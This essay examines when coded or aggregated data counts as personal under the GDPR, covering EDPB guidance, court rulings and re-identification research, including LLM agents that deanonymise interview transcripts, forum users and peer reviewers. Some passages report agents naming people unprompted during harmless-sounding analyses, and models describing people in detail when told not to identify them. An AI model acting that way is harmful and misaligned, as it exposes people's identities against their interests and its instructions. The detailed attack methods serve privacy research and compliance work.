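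The developer's position depends first on who decides what happens to the records. Suppose the developer chooses its own purposes and methods and never sends the records back. In an almost identical example involving a research institute, the EDPB concludes that whether the data are personal should be assessed from the institute's perspective. It does not conclude that the data are anonymous, because that depends on whether the institute can identify people from them. If the developer keeps the records in a closed system, holds no other information about the patients and has no legal way to obtain the key, the records are probably anonymous in its hands. If it also owns a pharmacy's customer database, it might be able to identify patients without the hospital's key by matching dates and drugs across the two datasets.

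If the hospital instead hires the same developer to build the system on its instructions, the developer is a processor. The EDPB assesses identifiability for processors from the controller's perspective, so the records are personal data for the developer even though it cannot identify any patient. The developer needs a contract with the hospital and must follow the hospital's instructions, secure the records, and report breaches to the hospital.

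The outcomes differ even though the file and the developer's knowledge are the same in both cases. The EDPB derives the rule from the purpose of the GDPR, since a controller could otherwise escape the law by sending coded data to a contractor. The rule is also less of a burden on the developer than it seems, because a processor that cannot tell which record belongs to a patient can pass the patient's request to the hospital, which can identify the record. No one has a duty to help an independent developer in this way.

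The rule does, however, give developers a reason to claim independence, because a company that can identify nobody has lighter duties when it uses the records for its own products than when it uses them only for the hospital. A label in the contract should not decide whether a developer is independent, because the EDPB's test is whether the company in fact determines the purposes and means. Many arrangements will involve both kinds of use, for instance when a developer builds a tool for the hospital and also uses the records to improve a general model. Each use then needs a separate assessment.

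Records that are not personal data for an independent developer can become personal data if the developer passes them on. Suppose it gives them to an insurer that has the patients' names, admission dates and diagnoses. Under the draft, the records are personal for the insurer and for the transfer itself. They also become personal "indirectly" for the developer, by the reasoning that the CJEU used for Scania's vehicle numbers. This requires that the developer is reasonably likely to be able to transfer the data, and that nobody can rule out that the recipient has reasonable means to identify the people. A developer that knows little about the recipient's other databases will struggle to rule that out.

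The draft does not explain what this means for training that the developer completed before the transfer. But if the developer is reasonably likely to give the data to someone else, the draft counts doing so as one of the developer's own means of identification. A developer that always planned to sell the records to insurers therefore probably held personal data from the start. One that decided to sell only years later has a better argument that its earlier training fell outside the GDPR.

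The same reasoning applies to results sent back to the hospital. If the developer returns a risk score for each code, the hospital can attach each score to a patient. The EDPB's example of the independent institute rules out any return of the data, so a developer that sends back individual scores cannot rely on that example.

### Stolen card numbers in the UK

A British dispute tested how the relative approach applies when the recipients stole the data. In 2017 and 2018, attackers collected payment details from DSG Retail's systems as customers paid. They obtained about 5.6 million card records, according to Slaughter and May's *Identifiability in controllers' hands is key outcome of the DSG Retail appeal* (2026). Most of these records contained only the card number and expiry date. The attackers could not identify the cardholders from these details, but DSG could. The regulator, the ICO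 (2026), says the attack affected at least 14 million people. It fined DSG £500,000 in 2020 for poor security.

DSG argued that the law required it to guard only against unlawful processing of personal data, and that card numbers without names were not personal data in the attackers' hands. The First-tier Tribunal rejected this argument, but the Upper Tribunal accepted it in 2024. The Court of Appeal ruled for the ICO in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026), holding that a controller that can identify the people in the data must protect it against everyone, including thieves who cannot identify them.

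The judges relied partly on the consequences of DSG's reading. Under that reading, a company would have no duty to take measures against a ransomware gang that locks its files without knowing who its customers are, even though such an attack can seriously harm those customers. The judges also relied on *EDPS v SRB*, in which the CJEU adopted the controller's perspective for the duty to inform. The Court of Appeal adopted the same perspective for the duty of security and sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal.

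The case fell under the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, but the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the same reasoning to apply to current incidents (*DSG v ICO*, 2026). If so, the hospital in the example cannot defend weak security by arguing that its coded records would mean nothing to a hacker. But if an independent developer holds a copy and cannot identify the patients, it is not a controller whose data the Court of Appeal's rule protects. The patients would have to show that the developer's copy is personal data for some other reason, such as the likelihood that it will leak to someone who can identify them.

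### What the ruling lets developers do

Commentators disagree about how much *EDPS v SRB* changed. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, called the judgment ground-breaking and a clear departure from the position of data protection authorities, which had treated pseudonymised data as always personal (essay reposted in Centennial Man, *More or less personal…*, 2025). *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection Law* (Chiara, 2025) presents it as confirming the relative approach. Both descriptions are defensible, because the CJEU had since *Breyer* asked whether a particular holder could identify the person, but many authorities had not applied that test to pseudonymised data.

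The lawyer Charalambous, writing about AI training in *It's nothing personal*, sees a potentially significant shift in what businesses can do with datasets that appear de-identified. An independent developer could gain a lot, because the GDPR does not apply to its training if the coded records are anonymous to that developer. Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026), in *The EDPB's draft anonymization guidelines*, also read the judgment as allowing one dataset to have different statuses, but they note that concerns about re-identification and compliance remain.

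The more cautious reading fits the judgment better. The CJEU held that pseudonymisation *may* prevent others from identifying people, so the developer still has to show that it does so in its own case. The supplier keeps its duties, and a processor gets no benefit from the ruling. The ruling can help a developer that buys a limited set of coded records for its own purposes and keeps them separate from its other data. But companies that train general models tend to combine data from as many sources as they can, and each new source may contain what they need to identify someone.

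### Names left in free text

Replacing identifiers with codes works for columns, but a discharge record usually also contains a letter or a doctor's notes, where the patient's name may appear mid-sentence. The comments the SRB collected had the same weakness, since a random code cannot hide a shareholder who signs their comment. For free text, developers use software that looks for names and deletes or replaces them.

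Such software typically uses a model that labels each word according to its context. The model's recall is the share of names in the text that it finds, and its precision is the share of the words it flags that are names. Raising one tends to lower the other. A tool set to catch every possible name may also delete "Parkinson" from "Parkinson's disease", which makes the text less useful for training a medical model.

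A recall of 98% sounds high, but the number of missed names grows with the dataset. If a collection contains 10 million mentions of names, the tool finds 9.8 million and leaves 200,000. Even at 99.9%, it leaves 10,000. A single document can also mention the same person several times. If a letter names the patient five times and the tool's errors are independent, the chance that at least one mention survives is

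1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or nearly one in ten. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent. A tool that fails on an unusual name will probably fail on it again in the next paragraph. Fewer letters then contain a missed name, but those that do may contain it throughout, and the failures fall on people whose names are rare enough to identify them.

A second tool that also had 98% recall would reduce the 200,000 missed names to 4,000 if its errors were independent of the first tool's. But tools that learned from similar text tend to miss the same misspellings, nicknames and foreign names, so more would probably remain. Another method is to replace each name the tool finds with an invented one, so that a reader cannot easily tell which names in the text are real. This makes a missed name harder to exploit but leaves it in the text, where someone who already knows the patient may still recognise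 it.

An average also doesn't show which kinds of name a tool misses. A developer has to measure recall on a sample of its own text in which people have marked the names by hand, because a tool that does well on typed hospital letters may do badly on chat messages without capital letters. The sample has to be large enough to include rare names, and the people marking it will also miss some names.

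Even if every name were removed, the remaining text could still identify people. Any neighbour could identify "the mayor's daughter, admitted after the fire at the school". A clinical note also contains its author's judgments, which relate to the doctor. Removing the patient's name does not hide a doctor whose initials are at the end of the note.

Some of the 200,000 missed names would not be personal data, because they would belong to dead people or fictional characters, or be too common to identify anyone without more detail. But like the résumés in CommonPool, the names of a few thousand real patients would be enough to bring the whole dataset under the GDPR, because the developer does not know where the missed names are and so cannot treat them separately.

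## How records without names are traced back to people

Re-identifying a person from a record without a name usually depends on uniqueness and linkage. A record is unique when nobody else shares its combination of details. Linkage means matching the record to another one about the same person, such as one that lists the same details beside a name.

### Uniqueness in a country of 10 million

Imagine a country of 10 million people and a dataset that gives everyone's sex, date of birth and district. With two sexes, 29,200 possible birth dates (80 years of 365 days) and 1,000 districts, the number of possible combinations, or cells, is

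2 × 29,200 × 1,000 = 58,400,000

There are almost six cells for every person. If people fall into the cells evenly at random, the chance that a given person shares a cell with nobody is

(1 − 1/58,400,000)^9,999,999 ≈ e^(−0.171) ≈ 0.84

so about 84% of people are alone in theirs. No single detail comes close to this, since on average 10,000 people live in each district and 342 share each birth date. Making the birth date less precise changes the result dramatically:

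| Birth detail | Cells | Average people per cell | Share of people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full date | 58,400,000 | 0.17 | 84% |
| Month and year | 1,920,000 | 5.2 | 0.5% |
| Year | 160,000 | 62.5 | practically none |

People are not spread evenly across ages and districts, so the true figures would differ. A student in a university district shares the same details with many others, but a 97-year-old man in a mountain district may be the only person who matches his record, even if the dataset gives only his birth year.

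A record can also be unique in a file without being unique in the population. Suppose the hospital's 60,000 discharge records belong to 60,000 different patients from all over this country and give only sex, birth year and district. Each combination of the three then has 0.375 patients on average, and about 69% of the patients are the only ones in the file with their combination. But about 62 people in the country share each combination, so a stranger cannot tell which of them was in hospital. A colleague who knows that one of them was a patient there can still find that person's record at once.

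A common safeguard, k-anonymity, sets a minimum size for these groups. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of the chosen details that appears in it is shared by at least k records. The holder can achieve this by making values coarser or deleting rare records. The smallest group determines k, so the man in the mountains, who is alone in his group, makes k equal to 1 even though the average is 62 people per cell.

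k-anonymity leaves a good deal open. The holder has to guess which details an outsider might know, and an admission date that appears in no public register may be familiar to the patient's whole office. If all k people in a group have the same diagnosis, nobody needs to find the right record to learn it. Two hospitals can each publish a k-anonymous table and still expose a patient who visited both, if only one diagnosis appears in both of that patient's groups. And when records are long, as with hundreds of purchases or pages of free text, hardly any two agree, and the holder would have to destroy most of the information to make them agree.

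### No Record Isolation and No Linkage

The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines set three criteria, which cover uniqueness, linkage and inference. Data meets the uniqueness criterion, called No Record Isolation, if it contains no combination of values that is unique to one person. The holder can usually test this on the data alone, after grouping all the rows that belong to the same person. Records that contain more information are more likely to be unique. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a table listing five patients' sex, date of birth, postcode and autoimmune diagnosis. The table fails the criterion because each patient has a unique combination of values.

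Data fails the No Linkage test if someone could match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in another dataset, so the holder has to look beyond its own data. In another example that PPC Land describes, a board game shop removes its customers' names from its purchase records. The shop's data still fails if those records match entries on a public website where people list the games they own. Adding errors to the data is an unreliable defence, because some matching methods tolerate errors and it is hard to know how many are enough. The EDPB thinks data is likely to pass if nobody has recorded the information elsewhere and it doesn't correlate with similar information about the same person. Answers to an opinion poll without demographic questions might pass, as might a bodily measurement that varies over time and is similar in many patients.

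If the data fails either criterion, the holder must continue the analysis, because failure alone does not make the data personal. If the data fails No Record Isolation, the holder asks whether anyone could single out a person by combining the unique records with other information they could find. If it fails No Linkage, the holder checks whether the joined data identifies someone directly and, if not, runs the criteria again on the joined data. The holder can also switch to the contextual procedure. The hospital file might pass that procedure even though 69% of its patients are unique, provided that nobody likely to see the file knows who was a patient.

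One of the EDPB's examples seems too lenient. As PPC Land summarises it, a cinema runs a survey with thirty free-text questions. Nearly every set of answers is unique, but the data can still be anonymous because nothing ties a set to an identifiable person. That holds only if the respondents have not expressed similar opinions elsewhere, and people often discuss films online. One of the best-known linkage studies used film ratings.

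### The classic studies

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) begins its history with the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who used census figures to calculate that ZIP code, birth date and sex together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. Her result is close to the 84% in the imaginary country because the arithmetic is much the same.

Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that behaviour identifies people too. Netflix had published film ratings by about 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. They scored possible matches, giving extra weight to films that few people had rated and allowing for mistakes in ratings and dates. Eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, were enough to pick out 99% of records if the dates were accurate to within two weeks. They also matched a few subscribers'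 private viewing records to their public profiles on the film website IMDb.

Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues did similar work on movements and spending. Among 1.5 million mobile phone users tracked for 15 months, four points in place and time were enough to single out 95%. Among 1.1 million people's card payments over three months, four purchases were enough for 90%. Both studies measured how many people had unique records, without identifying anyone by name. A dataset also rarely includes the whole population, so a record that seems to match one person might belong to someone else with the same details. In 2019 Luc Rocher, Julien Hendrickx and de Montjoye developed a statistical model that estimates, from an incomplete dataset, how likely a match is to be right. They estimated that 15 demographic details would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

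A small test can greatly overstate how many people are unique in a larger population. In the imaginary country, a test on 1,000 people would find practically everyone unique by sex, birth date and district. The share falls to 84% among 10 million people and, with the same number of districts, to 18% among 100 million. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) provides a general two-parameter model for making such forecasts. It gives a formula for correctness (κ), the fraction of people whom a technique identifies accurately. In the even-spread example, an attacker who guesses among everyone with the matching sex, birth date and district would correctly identify about 92% of people in a population of 10 million and 48% in one of 100 million.

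Rocher and colleagues suggest using the scaling law to examine advertising trackers and browser fingerprinting. In a University of Oxford press release (2025), de Montjoye recommends it for checking compliance with data protection law. The scaling law covers techniques that look for exact matches, so it is less useful for the newer attacks on free text.

How fast the risk falls as a dataset grows also depends on the data. In *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021) examined the argument that earlier findings apply only to small datasets. Using three months of location data, they found that the risk decreases only slowly.

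### Language models that link accounts

The classic attacks needed data in columns and a specialist to design the matching. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested whether language models can do the matching without a specialist. They gave AI agents pools of 1,000 Netflix users and a few ratings from one of those users, with errors added to the star ratings and dates. With eight ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right user 99.0% of the time, about as often as the original method. With two, it succeeded in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the original method. Claude 4.5 succeeded in 53.3% of cases with two ratings, and its results varied a lot between runs.

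The same team also used search histories that the internet company AOL had released without names in 2006. After excluding people who had searched for themselves, they chose 40 histories full of references to particular places, jobs and interests. An agent with web access proposed identities, and the researchers were able to corroborate ten. Because they had picked promising cases, the result doesn't estimate the risk for an average AOL user. For an ordinary company, the most worrying finding is perhaps that agents identified people without being asked to. In a set of constructed cases, Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 while doing an analysis that sounded harmless. The EDPB has warned that identification can happen by accident, as it would if an analyst asked an agent for a summary and the agent named someone in the data.

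Lermen and colleagues tested an attack that identifies people from their writing. They measured recall, the share of people the attack correctly identifies, and precision, the share of its answers that are right, excluding people for whom it gives no answer.

The first experiment covered 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts. An agent then searched the web and correctly named 226 of the users (67%), at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. Of the names it gave, 90% were correct. In two smaller groups of Reddit users, it correctly identified 25% to 52% of the users, and 72% to 90% of its identifications were correct.

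The larger experiments matched one set of accounts to another. Language models summarised what each person had revealed, selected the most similar accounts, compared those closely and output a confidence level.

- Starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the system found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision. An adaptation of the Netflix method found 0.1%.
- The team split the comments of Reddit users into an earlier and a later account, with a year's gap between them. Searching for 5,000 users among 10,000 candidates, the system found about a third at 99% precision.
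- Using only Reddit users' opinions on films, it found 2.8% at 99% precision. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

The film results are directly relevant to the EDPB's cinema survey. A respondent who reviews films every week under a real name might well be traceable from thirty free-text answers, while someone who has hardly ever written about films is fairly safe from being identified.

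### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

On 4 December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI tool called Anthropic Interviewer asked people how they use AI at work. The participants were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. Anthropic had redacted some details. Three groups of researchers have since tried to identify the participants.

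*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) shows that released interview transcripts can be traced to the participants' publications. The interviewer had asked scientists to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, and a description of unusual research can identify the person who did it. Of the 125 scientists' transcripts, 24 mentioned published work. A model with web search found the publication for six of those 24, and Li checked each match by comparing the transcript with the paper. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. The publication did not always identify the participant, because a paper may have many authors, but some of the works were theses with only one. Li reported the problem to Anthropic the day after the release.

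Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but, as of 8 January 2026, had done nothing further. Consent can be a legal ground for publishing personal data, but it does not affect whether the transcripts are personal data, because it does not make anyone harder to identify. Li also notes that the interviewer had told members of the general workforce that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

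Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11 people, and they judged nine of these identifications correct but could not confirm them with certainty. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) then covered all 1,250 transcripts. A first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 pointed to Anthropic's own dataset and three to businesses. Wen and Li repeated the search on the transcripts linked to individuals and kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This left 43 matches, or 3.4% of the transcripts. Repeating the search filters out random guesses, but some matches could still be wrong because a model can make the same mistake in every run.

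Because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, Wen and Li built a test with known answers. They took 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and had a language model write an interview for each, using facts from their public pages. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. Keeping only the answers that the model marked as highly confident raised precision, the share of answers that were correct, from 18–45% to 89–97% for the six strongest set-ups. On average across all the set-ups, these confident answers correctly identified 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors, probably because a professor's employer, field and publications point to one person, while many actors share a film's credits.

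They also measured how much removing names helps, using 143 of the interviews. Standard name-masking software lowered the models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. A tool that was trained on the models' searches and deletes the phrases they had used lowered average accuracy to 35.1%. The models identify people mostly from details such as a job, a project and a period of years, which name-masking software leaves in place.

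### Naming the author of a single text

In all these experiments on free text, the attacker had a transcript or a collection of posts, and usually a search engine. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text and asked who wrote it, with no web access, list of candidates or writing samples.

Their main test used 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 researchers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. One team member, who had co-chaired the conference's programme, ran this test alone so that the others never saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55.5% of the reviews, and Claude Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older, for 48.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol reached 22.3% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1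 Flash 5.4%.

Fable 5.2 also gave the correct username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, and for 69% of comments by people with more than 500 posts in the past year. The rate varied by forum, from 13% on one about anthropology to 79% on one about the programming language C++. A username is enough to identify someone under the GDPR, and it may also lead to years of that person's other posts.

Accuracy depends mostly on how much of a person's writing the model probably saw in training. Opus 5.5 recognised 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar and under 2% of texts by people it rated as unfamiliar. It named none of the Reddit users who had not posted in the forum before. Fable 5.2's confidence scores were a useful guide to its reliability. It reported a confidence of 25% or more in a quarter of its answers on public texts, and 87% of those answers were right.

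### Do these studies exaggerate the risk?

Some of these studies relied on small samples, unusual targets or matches that nobody verified. Li's six matches came from 24 transcripts, and Lermen and colleagues judged for themselves that their nine were correct. The Hacker News users had published their LinkedIn addresses, so they were not hiding their identities. Wen and Li's subjects had introduced themselves to the public, and the two researchers say their results are not an estimate for the general population.

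Sample size is now the weakest of these complaints. In the LinkedIn experiment, recall at 90% precision fell only from 68.3% to 55.2% as the pool of candidates grew from 1,000 to 89,000. The ICML study is large, has known correct answers, and let the model name anyone. But its reviewers were published researchers, so it doesn't settle the complaint about unusual targets.

A further problem gets less attention. In most of the account-matching tests, every person had a match waiting to be found. In reality most forum users may have no second account in the pool, and each of them is a chance for a false match. If a share π of people have a match, Lermen and colleagues give precision as

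precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

where t is the rate of correct matches and w the rate of wrong ones among people who have a match, and f is the rate at which the attack names somebody for people who have none. Take an invented attack with t = 50% and both error rates at 1%. If everyone has a match, its precision is 98%. If one person in 100 does, precision drops to 33%.

Lermen and colleagues calculate that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, their system would still find 9% of matches at 90% precision. That seems too optimistic. To reach that precision, the system could wrongly match only about one in a million people who have no match, and they tested only 5,000 such accounts. Even if the system had made no errors on those 5,000, its true error rate could still be about six in 10,000, which would put precision under 2%.

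The sceptics are therefore probably right about the average person. But for a dataset, a technique can succeed in the EDPB's sense if it works against a single individual, as long as the result is reliable enough for someone to treat that person differently. An attacker who is right about one record in 100 but cannot tell which one has not identified anybody. Confidence scores therefore matter more than headline rates. A model that correctly names 3% of participants, with scores that show which matches are correct, is a greater threat to a claim of anonymity than one that is right 20% of the time but gives every match the same score. On that standard, Li's handful of checked matches is stronger evidence than any percentage that the Anthropic transcripts include personal data.

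### What falling cost does to "reasonably likely"

Trying to trace all 1,250 transcripts back to people would cost at most $625 at Li's price, or $5,000 at the top of Lermen and colleagues' range. Neither sum looks disproportionate for a newspaper, an insurer or a determined private individual. These prices support the EDPB's view that cost is rarely an obstacle, and its expectation that AI would make scattered public information cheaper to gather.

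The results of Desai and colleagues go further than the EDPB's reasoning about public sources. A model can identify some writers from what it learned in training, so nobody has to gather any further information. Deleting old posts doesn't remove them from models that already exist. A developer that holds anonymous reviews or forum posts must therefore consider what an ordinary chatbot subscriber could learn by pasting one in.

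Safeguards in the models are a weak reason to discount this risk. Desai and colleagues found that models rarely refuse to name an author. Li, and separately Lermen and colleagues, explain that an attack can consist of tasks that look harmless. When Wen and Li instructed models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on their 143 interviews fell to 21.6%, but some models still retrieved the person's name and, without stating it, described the person in detail. Two of the five best set-ups in their main test used open-weight models, which anyone can run without a provider's controls.

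Even when searching is cheap, a better model cannot identify someone who has published nothing if no other source repeats the details in the record. The cost of searching used to protect people with a lot of public information about them too, but now it protects them very little. The holder of a dataset has to argue instead that no matching information exists, or that people who could use it will not get the data. That argument may well succeed for a locked-down file of routine blood tests, but it is hard to see how it could for interviews on the open web in which professionals describe their own work.

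Records can also become identifiable while they are in storage. Using web search on the same 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, released in July 2026, identified 95.1%. Wen and Li chose interviews in which at least one model could identify the person, which raises both percentages, but the two models were released only 15 months apart. A developer that plans to keep free text for several years should be able to foresee further progress of this kind.

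## When aggregated statistics reveal individuals

An organisation that publishes only totals and averages avoids most attacks on records, because it releases no records to match. But someone who has several totals about overlapping groups can sometimes work out one person's figure.

The EDPB gives the example of a company that publishes its total pay for each type of job. Its engineers together earn €550,000 a year. According to an internal report, the company has six engineers, and five of them form a team that costs €480,000. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the sixth earns €70,000, a method statisticians call differencing. The two groups contain six and five people, so a check only for small groups would not flag either total.

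Anyone with both the published total and the internal report can work out the salary by subtraction. If the company publishes the report too, that includes every reader. If the report stays inside the company and nobody can find the missing figure elsewhere, only people with access to the report can work out the salary.

### Small groups, missing answers and overlapping totals

Some totals reveal individuals without a second report. *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026) repeats an example from Nathan Goldschlag, formerly of the US Census Bureau. If a county has only one brewery, the published total of brewery workers in that county is the size of that brewery's staff. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own staff from the total to learn the size of the competitor's. The GDPR protects only people, while US census law also protects businesses, but the same subtraction works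 when a total covers only two patients with a rare disease.

An empty cell can reveal as much as a small one. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company asks its staff to rate its culture from 1 to 5 and tells each line manager only how many team members chose each answer. If everyone took part and nobody chose 4 or 5, the manager knows that every member of the team is critical of the culture. This result is less likely in a larger team, but when it happens, it still reveals every member's opinion to be critical.

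The usual remedy is to merge small groups into larger ones, which statisticians call coarsening. Dwork describes a county where this fails. It has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company, and the statistics office publishes only totals that cover two businesses. With invented figures, they might be:

| Published total | Staff |
|---|---|
| Both businesses in North Bend | 42 |
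| Both businesses in South Bend | 53 |
| Both breweries | 75 |
| Both bottling companies | 20 |

From these totals, the North Bend brewery could have any number of staff from 22 to 42. Now suppose the office adds a total of 38 for the two publicly owned businesses, which are the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company. The North Bend total and the new one together count the brewery twice and each bottling company once. Subtracting the bottling total therefore leaves twice the brewery's staff:

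42 + 38 − 20 = 60

The brewery has 30 employees, and the other three figures follow from that. Although every total covers two businesses, five of them together reveal the figure for each of the four businesses.

### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

A computer can solve the same kind of puzzle with billions of totals. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the Census Bureau's attempt to do this with its own publications.

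The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from it. Most were for census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. About 6.2 million blocks were inhabited, some by only one person. The Bureau released only a 10% sample of individual records and never identified an area with fewer than 100,000 people in them. It was much less careful with tables. Before compiling them, it swapped some households with others elsewhere, but it added no further protection to the block totals because it assumed that aggregation was enough.

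The reconstruction used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which gave block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Each published count gives an equation, since the number of people in a block who fit a description must equal the count. Software then searched for a list of people that satisfied all the equations. For a block in South Dakota with one resident, three tables are enough to show that he was a white, non-Hispanic man aged 25 to 29. Larger blocks need an algorithm, but an analyst with standard optimisation software could run it.

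Abowd and colleagues also calculated how much two lists could differ and still fit the same tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one list was possible. An outsider can do the same calculation and identify these blocks without seeing any confidential data. These results use single years of age up to 21, then mostly bands of two to five years. Leaving out two of the 34 sets of tables reduces the number of people in blocks with only one possible list from 97 million to 83 million, so each additional publication can expose people whose records were uncertain from the earlier ones.

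The reconstructed list has no names. To add them, the team matched it by block, sex and age to commercial files from around 2010 that contained names, addresses and birth dates but no self-reported race or ethnicity. Each match attached a race and ethnicity to a named person. The team then checked the matches against the real census responses and found that 41.2% were right.

### How much of it was chance?

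The Bureau had released early results in 2019 and 2021. By its count, 46.48% of the reconstructed records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, objected that the Bureau had never compared this match rate with what guessing would achieve. They simulated 10,000 blocks, drew random combinations of age and sex, and found a matching person 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity of their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's figure.

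They also pointed out that the Bureau's match rate was three times as high in large blocks as in small ones. A real reconstruction should work best in small blocks, whereas a random guess is more likely to match someone in a large one. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) added that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, so the Bureau's was one of many.

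The calculation for individual blocks is a fairly good answer to Muralidhar's objection, because only one reconstruction is possible for 97 million people, at least when ages are grouped into bands. The Bureau's side also found a flaw in the simulation, which counts a guess as right if anyone in the block fits it. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), guessing "50-year-old woman" every time would count as right 57% of the time by this method, although such women were less than 1% of the population. Abowd and colleagues instead let each real person match only one record.

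The more important reply concerns which people the attack gets right. The percentages below are the share of matches that have the correct race and ethnicity when the attacker uses the commercial files. The bottom row covers people in the certain blocks whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common one in their block, and who are each the only person there of their sex and age band.

| People | Reconstruction | Guessing the block's most common group | Guessing in proportion to the block |
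|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Unique people who differ from their neighbours | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

Ruggles and Van Riper were therefore wrong to conclude that the attack poses no credible threat. For the average person it works slightly worse than guessing, as they said, but it reveals a great deal about a minority of people. They also conceded that one of the published tables can be rearranged into individual records with near-perfect accuracy, apart from exact ages.

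The 95.4% (560,000 correct out of 587,000 matches) covers only people whom the commercial files placed in the correct block. An outsider could not tell which addresses were out of date, so a real attack would be wrong more often. Abowd and colleagues also ran the attack with names, addresses and ages taken from the census itself. This version produced answers for 2.4 million of the 3.4 million people in this group, and 95.2% of those answers were right.

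The critics also say the harm is small, since age, sex and race are often available from public sources such as voter registers. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, adds that there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers. But the attack left out other 2010 census tables on households and family relationships. According to Abowd and colleagues, reconstruction could also reveal who was in a same-sex marriage or had an adopted child. However, few organisations publish anything close to 150 billion statistics. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, reports no other known successful attack of this type on statistics that an organisation had actually published.

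### Finding out who was in the data

Learning that a person was in a dataset can be harmful in itself. If everyone in the dataset has HIV, anyone who can show that Alex is in it has learned Alex's diagnosis. Working out whether someone is in a dataset is called membership inference, and it can work even when every group in the statistics is large.

In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that aggregated genetic statistics can reveal whether a particular person's DNA is included in them. Studies of a disease used to publish how common each genetic variant was among the patients, at hundreds of thousands of positions in the genome. An attacker who has someone's DNA profile can check, at each position, whether the patients' average is shifted from the general population's towards that person's variant. A single position is weak evidence, because one patient barely moves the average. But if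 the person was in the study, the tiny shifts mostly point the same way, and they add up. Homer's team could detect someone who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. The US National Institutes of Health then removed such statistics from open access.

A simple model shows why large groups are not enough. If the study has *n* patients and publishes averages for *m* independent positions, a patient's total score is higher than a non-patient's by roughly

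√(*m*/*n*)

standard deviations. With 1,000 patients and ten positions this is 0.1, which is useless to an attacker. With 100,000 positions it is 10, which leaves practically no doubt. Neighbouring positions in a real genome are correlated, so the true figure is lower. The attacker also needs the DNA profile in the first place, which a testing company may have but a stranger usually doesn't. Still, a minimum group size can't prevent this attack unless the organisation also limits how many statistics it publishes about the same people.

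### Which inferences count

People often draw conclusions about others from statistics. If every such conclusion made the statistics personal data, almost nothing would be anonymous. The EDPB's third criterion, No Inference, therefore covers only inferences from the data that are both specific and meaningful.

An inference is specific if it is about a single identified or identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and it must rely on the data being tested, which excludes anything someone could infer from general knowledge or facts about the whole population. The inference about the sixth engineer's salary is both specific and meaningful. A guess that Connor likes green because it is a popular colour is specific but not meaningful.

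The EDPB applies this to a bank whose anonymised records of old loans show that people with a certain combination of attributes often fail to repay. A new applicant has these attributes, so the bank concludes that she is a high risk. This conclusion is personal data about her, and the GDPR applies to what the bank does with it. But the old records don't become personal data about her, because none of them came from her.

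When the person is in the dataset, it is harder to tell whether an inference about them relies on their data. The EDPB would prefer the organisation to trace how the inference arises. If that is impossible, for instance because an opaque algorithm produced the inference, the organisation can generate the output twice, once from the full dataset and once from a copy without the person's records. If the inference can be drawn only from the first output, it relies on that person's data. An organisation that has deleted the original dataset can instead try to show that general knowledge would have led to the same inference.

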